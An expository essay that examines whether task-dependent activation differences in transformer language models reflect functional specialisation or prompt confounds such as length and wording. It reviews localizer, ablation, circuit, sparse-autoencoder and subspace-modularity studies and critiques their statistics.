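# Do task-dependent activation differences in transformers show functional specialisation or prompt confounds?

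## What is measured, and what would count as specialisation

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. It writes by picking one, appending it and repeating the process. To make each prediction, the model computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone who has the model's weights can record. Researchers who do this for different kinds of text, such as arithmetic problems, Python code and short stories, usually find that the average activations differ. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Neural Activation Patterns Across Language Model Architectures*, ran six small models on prompts from twelve categories. One summary of attention averaged 196 on mathematical reasoning and 47 on requests for scientific explanations. They took the high figure as confirmation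 that mathematics is computationally complex, but it might reflect only the length, wording or layout of the prompts. Which interpretation is right depends a good deal on what the number measures and what "specialisation" means.

### From prompt to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for building them. A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, numbers, punctuation marks or spaces. "Solve: 2x + 7 = 19", one of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's prompts, becomes roughly ten tokens, depending on the tokenizer. The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, each vector has 4,096 entries. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running state that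 each token position carries through the layers.

A layer changes the running state by adding to it, twice. Attention heads go first, and their job is to bring in information from other positions. For the token at position $i$, a head computes weights $A_{ij}$ over the positions $j$ it can draw on, which in a left-to-right model are $i$ itself and everything before it. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. The head takes a weighted sum of what those positions hold, transforms it, and adds the result to the state at $i$. Next comes the feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, write it as a sum over neurons, leaving out constant terms:

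$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i \sigma(w_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the state at one position, $w_i$ contains the neuron's input weights, $v_i$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the state, and $\sigma$ is a simple function that typically maps negative inputs to zero or close to zero. The neuron's activation is $\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

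Each component adds its output to one shared state, so the input to any component is the sum of what earlier components put out, as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) note in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*. This makes specialised components harder to identify. A neuron in layer 20 may have different activations on code and on stories only because layer 2 added something different to the state, while applying the same operation to both.

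Researchers measure activations in several places. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) uses the running state after every layer, which gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units for Llama-3-8B. Zhang and colleagues measured feed-forward neurons, and attention studies record the weights $A_{ij}$. Each coordinate of the running state sums the outputs of many components, whereas a neuron is a single component with its own input weights and output vector. "This unit responds to code" therefore means different things for a coordinate and for a neuron.

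### The statistics and how to pool them

A prompt of $T$ tokens gives each unit $T$ activations, $a_1,\dots,a_T$, and a comparison between prompts needs one. The usual pooling rules are the last token, the mean and the maximum:

$$a_T,\qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t,\qquad \max_t a_t$$

A unit's score can depend heavily on how its activations are pooled across tokens. A unit with activations 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0 over a six-token prompt scores 0 by last token, 1 by mean and 6 by maximum. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) used the last token, which makes the score depend heavily on how the prompt ends. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) averaged over tokens, which dilutes a brief strong response. Zhang and colleagues took the maximum, which can only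 stay the same or rise as a prompt gets longer.

Other statistics summarise a whole layer. The simplest is the mean over its $N$ units, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i$. Moghadasi and Ghaderi compute this for the final layer and call it a mean activation magnitude, but their formula averages signed values, so positive and negative activations cancel. Their mean for BLOOM-560M is −1.84, and a magnitude cannot be negative. The formula also doesn't specify which token positions the activations come from.

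The share of near-zero values, or sparsity, is the fraction of a layer's units that fall below a threshold $\epsilon$ in absolute value:

$$S=\frac{|\{i:|h_i|<\epsilon\}|}{N}$$

Moghadasi and Ghaderi set the threshold at $\epsilon=0.01$ and report the sparsest layer. A fixed threshold makes comparisons between models unreliable, because dividing all of a layer's activations by ten and multiplying the next weights by ten makes the network look much sparser without changing what it computes. A more robust approach is to zero increasing numbers of the small activations and measure how many the model tolerates losing. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in four sizes of Google's Gemma model, the tolerable level varied from task to task with no clear trend.

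Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weights. For one head and one position,

$$H_i=-\sum_j A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$$

Entropy is 0 when all the weight is on a single token and $\log n$ when it is spread evenly over $n$ tokens. Moghadasi and Ghaderi average over heads and layers but sum over positions, so prompt length directly affects the result because each extra token adds a term. Entropy also varies with depth. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) plotted it layer by layer for 11 tasks in three models and found a similar curve each time, with entropy falling sharply in the early layers, rising and slowly declining in the middle, then rising again before a final drop. Any specialisation this shows is by layer and depends little on the kind of task.

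To pick out individual units, researchers compute a selectivity score from two sets of prompts, $A$ and $B$. Such a contrasting pair of sets is a localizer, a term borrowed from brain imaging. With means $\bar a_A,\bar a_B$, variances $s_A^2,s_B^2$ and $n_A,n_B$ prompts, the two common scores are Welch's t and Cohen's d:

$$t=\frac{\bar a_A-\bar a_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A+s_B^2/n_B}},\qquad d=\frac{\bar a_A-\bar a_B}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

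where $s_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread within a set. Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who were looking for units that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, recorded each unit at the last token, took absolute values, computed $t$ and kept the top 1% of units. (The absolute value hides some things. A unit that swings from −5 on one set to +5 on the other gets a score of zero.)

With $n$ prompts in each set and equal spreads, $t=d\sqrt{n/2}$, so $t$ grows with the number of prompts even when $d$ stays the same. AlKhamissi and colleagues used 240 stimuli per set, and at that size a slight difference of $d=0.2$ already gives $t\approx2.2$. Jamaa and colleagues used ten stories per set in one of their localizers, where the same $t$ requires a $d$ of about 1. A unit can therefore have a large $t$ even if it hardly distinguishes the two kinds of prompt.

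### Response, need and distinct computation

Papers in this field use "specialised" for at least three claims, some harder to establish than others. The weakest is that a part of the model is more active on one category of prompt than on others. A stronger claim is that one task depends on the part more than other tasks do, so removing the part harms that task most. The strongest is that the part performs a computation for one task that other tasks do not use at all.

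A selectivity score measures only response. Suppose a neuron activates at 3 on every token that is a number and at 0 on all others, and that numbers make up 40% of the tokens in a set of arithmetic prompts and 2% in a set of stories. Its mean activation is then 1.2 on arithmetic and 0.06 on stories, so any localizer will select it.

If we remove the number-marking neuron we found and another neuron also marks numbers, the model still adds correctly, so arithmetic never needed the one we removed. If there is no such backup, the model fails at arithmetic but still handles most stories, which looks like specialisation in a much stronger sense. However, the neuron does the same thing to "14" in a sum as to "1914" in a war story. Removing it affects stories less because they contain fewer numbers.

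A neuron can be necessary for a task even if its activation doesn't differ between tasks. For example, a neuron with an activation of 3 on every token of every prompt would have a selectivity of zero, but removing it might still cause the model to fail at arithmetic.

The looser usage is common. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) scores each neuron by the difference between its probability of firing on factual-recall prompts and on reasoning prompts, and treats a high score as strong specialisation. Nearly a third of the feed-forward neurons passed a significance test. This is strong evidence that neurons respond differently to the two kinds of prompt, since many fired for one and not the other. An intervention would be needed to find out whether recall or reasoning would suffer without those neurons.

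### Ablation, circuits and features

The basic intervention is ablation, which overwrites a component's activation to test which behaviours get worse. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) defines the importance of a unit $u$ for a task as the change in accuracy when $u$ outputs zero, so a negative value means that the unit was helping. Hanna and colleagues explain that activations are seldom exactly zero, so a drop in performance after zeroing may come from pushing the network into a state that never occurred in training. Replacing the activation with its average over a dataset disturbs the network less, and patching in the activation from another real prompt disturbs it even less. The choice of replacement can change a result. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) measures selective necessity by ablating a component to its mean and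 comparing the loss of accuracy on a task with the loss on a control in the same format. Mean ablation did not detectably lower accuracy on the control, but zeroing one feed-forward layer lowered it by 22 percentage points without lowering accuracy on the task itself. Ablating units one at a time is slow, so many studies estimate the effect with attribution patching, which multiplies the difference in a unit's activation between two prompts by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation.

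Experiments that compare how strongly neurons respond to a task with how much the model needs them for it give mixed results. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) ranked neurons by their selectivity for Chinese or English, removed the top fraction, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting each language. When neurons were ranked by a gradient-based estimate of causal effect, removing the Chinese set hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models tested, while removing the English set hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. When neurons were ranked by difference in activation, each language's set passed this test in seven of nine models. Both rankings show some language-specific structure, but which language looks localised depends on the ranking used.

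*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) disabled neurons selective for agents, the doers of an action in a sentence, and then fine-tuned each model to label such roles. The score for agents fell by 2.9% and 1.9% in the two smallest models, but rose by 1.9% and 14.4% in two larger ones. These are single training runs, so the exact figures deserve little weight. By contrast, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that ablating neurons selective for one sense of an ambiguous word shifted predictions three to five times as much as ablating matched groups of neurons, in models of up to 345 million parameters. In models of 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1, and the shifts were tiny in all the models. A neuron's selective response is therefore some evidence that the model needs it, at least in small models, but this evidence is easy to overrate.

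Redundancy also makes the failures harder to interpret. If two parts can do the same job, removing only one doesn't reveal its role. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes how it undermined the hope that activation and lesion studies together would identify the regions both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, since such regions may not exist.

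Circuit analysis is meant to test sufficiency directly. A circuit is a small subgraph of the model's components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. According to Hanna and colleagues, it is generally no more than 5% of the whole. To test a circuit, they run the model on an input such as "The keys on the cabinet" and overwrite everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted input, "The key on the cabinet". If the model still predicts "are", the circuit is faithful. We can compare the circuits for two tasks by counting shared connections, or by a transfer test, which runs one task's circuit on the other task. These comparisons may disagree, because circuits that share few connections may still perform each other's tasks. The transfer test bears more directly on the claim about distinct computation.

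Sparse autoencoders let researchers study features instead of single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, $h\approx b+\sum_j f_j d_j$, with most of the $f_j$ at zero. Each direction $d_j$ is a feature and $f_j$ is its activation. Features are often easier to name than neurons, but selecting a feature because it is active on reasoning text still relies only on what it responds to. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined top-ranked features selected this way in several models and found that, depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of them got more than half of their total activation from just 30 tokens.

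### Modularity

Modularity is a further claim, about groups of parts. Zhang and colleagues split it into two claims, that individual neurons specialise and that neurons with the same function cluster in modules that perform that function. Neurons can specialise without clustering. *Distributed Specialization* (2025), a study of neurons that matter for rare tokens, contrasts neurons that act together but are scattered through the network with tightly interconnected local groups, and only the local groups would count as modular.

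Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor for a stricter list of criteria. A module carries out a sub-function of a larger task, operates only on certain kinds of input, can break without disturbing other modules, and has limited access to information outside itself. High activation on one category is relevant to the second criterion but provides very little evidence about the others. The same caution applies to brains. *Beyond modular and non-modular states* points out that finding activity in distinct regions does not establish that the underlying processes could be altered separately.

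Béna and Goodman also show that wiring is a poor guide to function. They trained toy networks made of two modules of 25 neurons, gave each module its own handwritten digit to recognise, and set a task that required the modules to share only one bit of information. Their measure of structural separation has a maximum of 0.5. Networks above 0.4, which by their formula have fewer than about one in nine of the possible connections between modules, still showed only weak specialisation. Marked specialisation appeared only close to complete separation. These are small recurrent networks, not transformers, but the results are a reason not to infer specialisation from a modular architecture.

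### The two positions

On the specialisation view, training pushes a language model towards a division of labour, which shows up as differences in activation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) defends a strong version of this view, in which language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning each rely on largely separate neurons, much as they rely on separate networks in the human brain. Its evidence comes from attribution and ablation, so the claim is about which neurons each task needs and how tasks group by the neurons they share. On the confound view, prompts from different categories differ in so many ways besides the task that activation statistics would differ even if the model used the same machinery for all of them, and a localizer will often pick out units that track those surface properties.

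Both explanations can be partly right, even about the same model. The gap in average attention entropy between mathematics prompts and science prompts could come almost entirely from differences in prompt length, while a few thousand neurons in that model matter a great deal for arithmetic and hardly at all for anything else. Those neurons would still be specialised, but their existence would not make the entropy gap evidence of specialisation.

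## The case for specialisation

A language model trained to predict the next word of anything people write needs many different skills, often at the same moment. Han and colleagues give the example of a detective novel near its end, where the next word may depend on who could have committed the crime, why they would have, and whether a bullet could have come through a particular window. If the same neurons performed all these computations, their signals would interfere, and every training update that improved one skill would risk disrupting the others. Giving each kind of computation its own neurons avoids both problems, so training should tend towards that arrangement.

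The human brain seems to be specialised in a similar way. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite patients with damage only to the brain's language areas, who have severe trouble with language but can mostly still do arithmetic, reason, and work out what other people believe. One explanation for this specialisation is that a brain uses less energy when only a few neurons are active at a time. A transformer saves no energy this way, as Han and colleagues point out, so if it develops the same divisions, the tasks are presumably the cause. Han and colleagues also cite precedents in other networks. Image networks that learned to recognise both faces and objects split into a subnetwork for each, and small recurrent networks that learned several tasks developed separate groups of units, each active during only one task.

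This makes specialisation plausible, but sharing neurons between tasks also has advantages, since a neuron that helps with two tasks can learn from the examples of both. How much a given model specialises is therefore an empirical question, which researchers have mostly studied by comparing activations on contrasting sets of text.

### Scoring neurons by what they predict

Zhang and colleagues made an early attempt in 2023, studying two Google models, T5 and Switch Transformer. They assembled 576 small yes-or-no problems of three kinds. Of these, 529 involved telling which of two senses a word had in a sentence, 39 involved telling true statements from false ones, and eight came from standard language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

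They then measured how well each neuron alone could solve each problem. For each neuron, they ranked the texts by its maximum activation on each one, from highest to lowest. At each positive example in the ranking, they calculated the share of texts up to that point that were positive, then averaged those shares. The result, called average precision, is 1 if every positive example ranks above every negative one, and about 0.5 for a neuron that ranks texts no better than chance when the two classes are equally large.

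The best neurons in the trained models scored far higher than the best in untrained copies with random weights. Neurons in the top 1% for one problem were more likely to be in the top 1% for another problem of the same kind than for one of a different kind. The division was partial, because some neurons did well on both facts and tasks.

The contrasts were fairly well controlled for their time. Both sets of sentences in a word-sense problem contain the same word, the false facts keep the relation and swap one entity, and the two classes of a task share a template. However, the design does not hold length or the rest of the vocabulary constant. A neuron that responds to words about money would separate the two senses of "bank" very well without disambiguating the word itself.

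Zhang and colleagues also tested whether neurons with the same function are grouped together. Some layers of Switch Transformer contain 16 separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and send each token to one of them. T5 has no such groups, so they used an existing method to sort each layer's neurons into 16 experts without changing what the model computes. They then counted the experts that held significantly more top-scoring neurons than expected by chance. For the language-understanding tasks, 12.0% of T5's experts met this criterion, compared with 0.7% when they grouped the same trained neurons at random. The gap was much smaller for word senses, at 33.8% against 25.2%. Random groups meet the criterion so often there because the lists of top neurons for different word senses overlap, so a neuron that appears on many lists is counted many times.

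For the causal test, they ranked T5's experts by how well their neurons predicted four of the tasks, then added random noise to the top experts in the last four layers. Disturbing 10% of the experts in those layers, about 3% of all the experts in the model, cut average accuracy by nearly 30%, to the level of guessing. When they disturbed more than 6%, accuracy fell further than when they added noise to the same number of individually top-ranked neurons, which suggests that the neurons in an expert work together.

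Performance also fell on five tasks that were not used to rank the experts. This shows that the experts matter beyond the four datasets used to find them, but it also weakens the case that they are specialised, because parts that every task needs may be general-purpose. The experiment measured the damage only on tasks of this kind, so it doesn't show whether the model could still distinguish word senses or recognise facts.

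The test on Switch Transformer was more selective but had a small effect. Zhang and colleagues restricted the last four layers to experts rich in task neurons, fine-tuned the model, and got an average score of 74.5 over seven tasks. The score was 72.8 with an equal number of other experts and 73.2 with no restriction. These differences are in the predicted direction, but excluding the experts rich in task neurons lowered the score by only 0.4 points, so the model doesn't depend on them much, at least after fine-tuning has let it adapt.

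### A language network

Much of the later evidence comes from a method neuroscientists use to find the language areas of an individual's brain. They scan the person reading sentences and reading lists of made-up words, and keep the regions that respond more strongly to the sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the same procedure to language models, using stimuli from the same brain research.

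They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, like "LUT REE UMLY LOND". They computed Welch's t for every unit of the running state at the last token, and treated the 1% of units that scored highest for sentences as the model's language network. In Llama-3-8B, that is about 1,310 units. They did this in 18 models and ablated the selected units in ten of them. As a control, they ablated the same number of units drawn at random from the rest of the model, using three different draws.

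Ablating the language units severely damaged the models' writing. Mistral-7B normally completes "The quick brown fox" as most people would, and it still did so after losing a random 1% of its units. Without the language units, it wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested the models on two grammar benchmarks, SyntaxGym and BLiMP, and on GLUE, a broader language-understanding benchmark. Ablating 0.125% of the units, about 164 in the Llama model, lowered performance with an effect size of d = 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units. Within GLUE, performance fell much more on judging whether a sentence is acceptable English and whether it is positive or negative than on two inference tasks.

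Next, they measured how the selected units respond to text they had not used in the selection: ordinary sentences, scrambled sentences, nonsense sentences with English grammar but invented content words ("AFTER THE BONTER MELIVERED THE PERLEN"), and scrambled nonsense. The brain's language areas respond most to ordinary sentences, less to scrambled sentences and nonsense sentences, and least to scrambled nonsense. The selected units showed a similar pattern on average across the ten models, but random units did not. The selected units also responded more to natural language than to arithmetic equations, C++ code or random characters.

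The comparison with equations and code is better evidence than the original contrast. The selection never used equations or code, so it did not force the units to respond weakly to them. AlKhamissi and colleagues also matched these stimuli to the others in number of tokens. In the localizer they matched the number of words, which is looser because a tokenizer tends to break a non-word into several pieces. Sentences and non-words also differ in how familiar and predictable their parts are, so units that track familiarity would pass the selection and would probably respond weakly to random characters too.

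The ablations show that the models need these units for language, but they can't show that the models need them only for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand its input, and so fails at any task put to it in words. Patients with damaged language areas, by contrast, mostly keep their other abilities. The benchmark results would have been much the same if the localizer had found units that the model needs to process text of any kind.

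They also tried to find units for reasoning and for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. For reasoning, they contrasted hard and easy arithmetic problems written out in words. For theory of mind, they contrasted ten stories in which a character has a false belief with ten in which a photograph, map or sign is out of date. They averaged activations over all the tokens of each prompt and tested ten models fine-tuned to follow instructions. If the reasoning units support reasoning, removing them should hurt performance most on difficult mathematics questions, which happened in three of the ten models. In four of the ten, removing the theory-of-mind units hurt answers to questions about characters' beliefs more than removing random units did. The other six showed no clear difference.

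If specialisation is real, the reasoning systems may be more spread out, or ten stories may be too few to find them. But a confound would also explain why the method worked best when the two sets of text differed most and became erratic when both were stories told in the same style.

### Finer contrasts in grammar

In their study of grammatical agreement, posted in December 2025 and published in 2026, Kryvosheieva and colleagues kept the localizer but made the two sets of text almost identical. They used BLiMP, which has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. Each pair contains a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ as little as possible. They selected the top 1% of units separately for each phenomenon, in seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

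To check that the selection was stable, each set of 1,000 pairs was split in half and the localizer was run on each half. The overlap between the two selections ranged from 63% to 95% depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% expected by chance. When each set was split into five parts of 200 pairs, between 21% and 84% of the units appeared in all five selections.

As a further control, they took only the grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and repeated the procedure. The overlap fell to 1.03%. This rules out the explanation that the localizer always picks the same few units with unusually large or variable activations. A superficial difference between the real sets could still explain the original overlap, because shuffling the labels would remove that difference too. For example, ungrammatical sentences contain words to which the model assigns low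 probability. The localizer would consistently select units that respond to such words across halves of the real data, but not in the control.

No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, whereas units that track surprise in general should turn up for every kind of error. The overlap between phenomena was concentrated in agreement, where one word has to match another in number or gender. Different types of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units, while agreement and other grammar shared only 6% to 8%. The highest overlap, 86%, was between two tests of agreement between a determiner and its noun, as in "this boy" and "these boys". One test makes the error by changing the noun and the other by changing the determiner. A unit that responded only to the form of the noun would distinguish the correct and incorrect versions in the first test but not in the second, so most of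 the shared units must respond to something about the combination of determiner and noun.

A control by Kryvosheieva and colleagues complicates this result. They replaced nouns or verbs in the grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. When they ran the localizer on pairs of original and altered sentences, the units it found had a 13.3% overlap with the agreement units. They describe this as somewhat lower than the overlap between types of agreement, and take it as a sign that the units mainly capture grammar. However, it is also well above the overlap between agreement and other kinds of grammar, so some of the overlap between types of agreement may reflect sensitivity to a change of word.

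Comparing languages provides a different kind of check, because the same rule applies to different vocabulary. In the multilingual model Gemma-3-4B, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that agreement units overlapped by 10% on average between English and Russian, and by 2.2% between English and Chinese. English and Russian use different alphabets, so shared words can't explain much of their overlap. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement. This result is harder to interpret, because languages with similar grammar are often related and have many words in common.

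For each phenomenon, the ablations used half of the pairs to find the units and the other half to test the model without them. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing the selected units and after removing the same number of random ones.

| Units ablated | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
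| 5%, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1%, set to a mean value | 7.88 | 5.82 |

Zeroing the smallest set of selected units does more than five times as much damage as zeroing random ones. At 5% of units, the difference almost disappears, mostly because zeroing a random 5% of the running state already does serious damage. The difference also shrinks when units are set to a mean value instead of zero. A mean is usually less disruptive, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a single mean over all units and layers, which could put an individual unit far from its usual value.

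The averages also hide large differences between models. When the top 1% of units were set to zero, Gemma lost 20.9 points and Mistral 12.7, but DeepSeek lost only 0.76, less than the average loss from random ablation. Phenomena whose units were more stable also weren't significantly more affected by ablation. So a localizer can find the same units every time even if removing them barely affects the model's performance. Each ablation was tested only on the phenomenon used to select the units, so the table doesn't show whether performance on other kinds of grammar would have fallen just as much.

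### Separate neurons for separate kinds of reasoning

Testing whether damage stays within one domain requires many tasks and a way to cross them. Han and colleagues ran the largest such test so far, with 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks concern language, mostly grammar. Twenty involve formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and short Python programs), nine concern the physical world, such as whether an object will float, and nine concern people, such as how someone feels after losing a competition.

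Each task consists of pairs of slightly different problems, such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =", that have the same number of tokens but different answers. Attribution patching then scores each feed-forward neuron by how much the change in its activation affects the answer. This selects neurons much better than comparing mathematics prompts with stories, because a neuron that responds equally to every arithmetic problem scores zero, however active it is.

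For each task, they kept the top 0.1% of neurons and compared the resulting sets using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. Using only these overlaps, an algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups that came close to matching the four intended domains, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

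The ablations targeted neurons selected for one task while the model worked on another, replacing each neuron's activation with its value on the alternative version of the problem. On average, this cut accuracy by 25.9% if the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5% if they weren't.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on same-domain tasks | Accuracy lost on other tasks |
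|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Social reasoning is the weakest case. Its ablation result is in the right direction but misses statistical significance, with p = 0.074.

The intervention inflates these losses somewhat. Giving a neuron its value from the other version of the problem gives the model evidence for the wrong answer, which is worse than giving it no evidence. The intervention also can't reveal neurons that do the same necessary work in both versions. If some neurons help the model read "132 - 129" and "130 - 129" in the same way, swapping their activations changes nothing. This might explain why language neurons seem to matter so little for reasoning. But Han and colleagues repeated the experiment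 in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with neurons set to zero or to their mean. The losses within a domain shrank, for example from 32.9% to 6.2% for formal reasoning when they used zeros, but they always remained larger than the losses in other domains. Removing language neurons by either method reduced performance in other domains by less than 1%.

The language units that a model can't do anything without are probably different from the language neurons here. The localizer of AlKhamissi and colleagues picks units in the running state that separate English from gibberish, and almost any task needs those. The language neurons here help decide, say, between "stand" and "stands". When Han and colleagues zeroed a larger set of them, the top 5%, and asked the model about a rubber band left in a hot car, it got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. When they zeroed the physical-reasoning neurons,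 the answers were fluent but the physics was wrong. This is a single example, but it is the pattern we would expect if the neurons were specialised.

The main remaining worry is that tasks of the same kind often share a format or a type of answer. Matching the two versions of a problem ensures that length doesn't determine which neurons are selected for a task, but it doesn't make arithmetic problems resemble social ones. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. Nearly all the arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers, so a neuron that makes the model more likely to write "7" than "8" could score highly on them without doing any arithmetic. The design limits this problem by including formal tasks with other kinds of answers, such as yes-or-no logic questions and programs that print words, and several social tasks with a two-example format like that of the physical ones.

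Han and colleagues ran two controls for such similarities. In the first, they tried to recover the same four groups from the wording of the prompts alone, which worked much less well than using neurons. The best measure of similarity in meaning, from SBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, scored 0.39, and simple vocabulary overlap scored 0.12, compared with 0.78 for neurons. In the second, two tasks in the same domain shared more neurons than their wording would predict. This advantage was smallest, though still significant, when similarity was measured with SBERT, so some of the grouping seems to reflect meaning.

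The other control used GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that does well on the language tasks and fails almost completely at the reasoning ones. The same analysis found a weaker grouping in GPT-2, and most of it disappeared when the language tasks were excluded. If the templates or answer types alone had created the groups, the groups should have appeared in GPT-2 as well. This is good evidence against that explanation, though a model this small may lack some of the neurons for wording and answer format that a larger one has.

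The word "modular" in the title is stronger than the overlaps warrant. Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard index of 12.9% share about 23% of their neurons, so most of the top neurons for one task are not among the top neurons for another task in the same domain. The separation between domains also depends on looking only at the most important neurons. With the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap is 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. The study best supports the view that each domain has a small core of its own neurons and that several domains share many more.

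### Modules without labels

All the studies so far chose in advance which texts to contrast, so a skeptic might suspect that the categories come from the researchers and not the model. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to search for groups without giving it the texts' subjects.

They ran three Qwen2.5 models, of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on a varied collection of instructions, with equal representation for different categories. For each neuron $i$ and text $j$ they computed an average activation strength $A_{ij}$ over all the tokens, adjusted so that neurons are comparable. The algorithm then divides the neurons into $K$ groups $U_1,\dots,U_K$ and the texts into $K$ groups $S_1,\dots,S_K$, and tries to make this product as large as possible:

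$$\frac{\sum_k\sum_{i\in U_k,\,j\in S_k}A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|}\;\times\;\frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

The first factor is the average activation of neurons on the texts paired with their group. The second penalises very small groups, because otherwise the algorithm could score well by putting almost everything in one group. The algorithm moves one neuron at a time to whichever group raises the product most, then does the same for the texts, and repeats both steps until no neuron or text changes group.

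The groups made sense to a human reader. With ten groups in the 3-billion-parameter model, one contained texts about algorithmic programming. With twenty, programming split into narrower groups, including one for analysing and debugging code. Yu and colleagues also tested whether the groups carry information about the kind of text. They described each text only by how strongly it activated each group of neurons, and trained a simple classifier to guess its category. With 15 groups in the largest model, the classifier was right for about 82% of new texts. Groups from K-means, a standard clustering method, gave 79%, so the information is fairly easy to find.

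These results show that differences between kinds of text are among the main patterns in a model's activations, and that researchers didn't create them by choosing the contrast. They are much weaker evidence of specialised computation. Balancing the categories doesn't match them for length, vocabulary or layout, and code differs from essays in all three, so neurons that respond to brackets and indentation would still form a programming group. Yu and colleagues also plot how strongly each group of neurons responds to each group of texts. The matching pairs stand out clearly, but the algorithm had searched for exactly that arrangement. It would be more informative to ablate the programming group and test whether the model can still write essays.

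### Specialised directions

The work above looks for specialised units or neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that specialisation may instead be found in combinations of neurons. Suppose a model keeps track of two quantities, $a$ for one task and $b$ for another, and stores them in two neurons as $a+b$ and $a-b$. Ablating either neuron harms both tasks, so neither looks specialised. But half the sum of the two neurons is $a$, and half their difference is $b$. Removing one of these combinations could disable one task and leave the other intact.

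They therefore distinguish three levels of modularity. At the strictest level, each function has its own neurons. The next allows a rotation of the activation space, as in the example. The loosest allows any reversible linear transformation, with limits on how much it can stretch the space. At each level, they use an optimisation procedure to search for two separate subspaces, one for each function, and leave everything else in a third. Proof requires a double dissociation, in which removing either function's subspace harms only that function.

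The clearest results come from small recurrent networks trained on 11 laboratory tasks. Saha and colleagues ablated neurons in one type of network and found no double dissociation between two unrelated tasks (a score of 0.00 on their index). The score rose to 0.37 when they allowed a rotation and to 0.47 when they allowed a general linear transformation. Another type of network, with a different activation function, scored 0.59 on neurons alone. Whether specialisation appears in single neurons can therefore depend on a technical detail of the network's design.

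For language models, they tried to separate grammar from meaning. They trained the transformation on sets that each contained a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a sentence with the same grammatical structure but different content. They then tested whether a new sentence's nearest neighbours shared its structure in the grammar subspace and its meaning in the meaning subspace. In one model, the grammar subspace's relative advantage at finding the sentence with matching structure was 0.33 when each subspace had to consist of whole neurons, 0.85 with a rotation and 0.94 with a general transformation. The figures for meaning were 0.16, 0.67 and 0.66.

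The language result is weaker than the one for recurrent networks because it relies on retrieval. It shows that a model represents grammar and meaning in separable directions, but Saha and colleagues did not remove either subspace and test what the language model could still do. The matching also leaves possible confounds. As Saha and colleagues acknowledge, paraphrases often share many words. This makes it easier to find a sentence with the same meaning. Sentences built on the same template share few words, but they probably have similar lengths, which could help retrieval in the grammar subspace.

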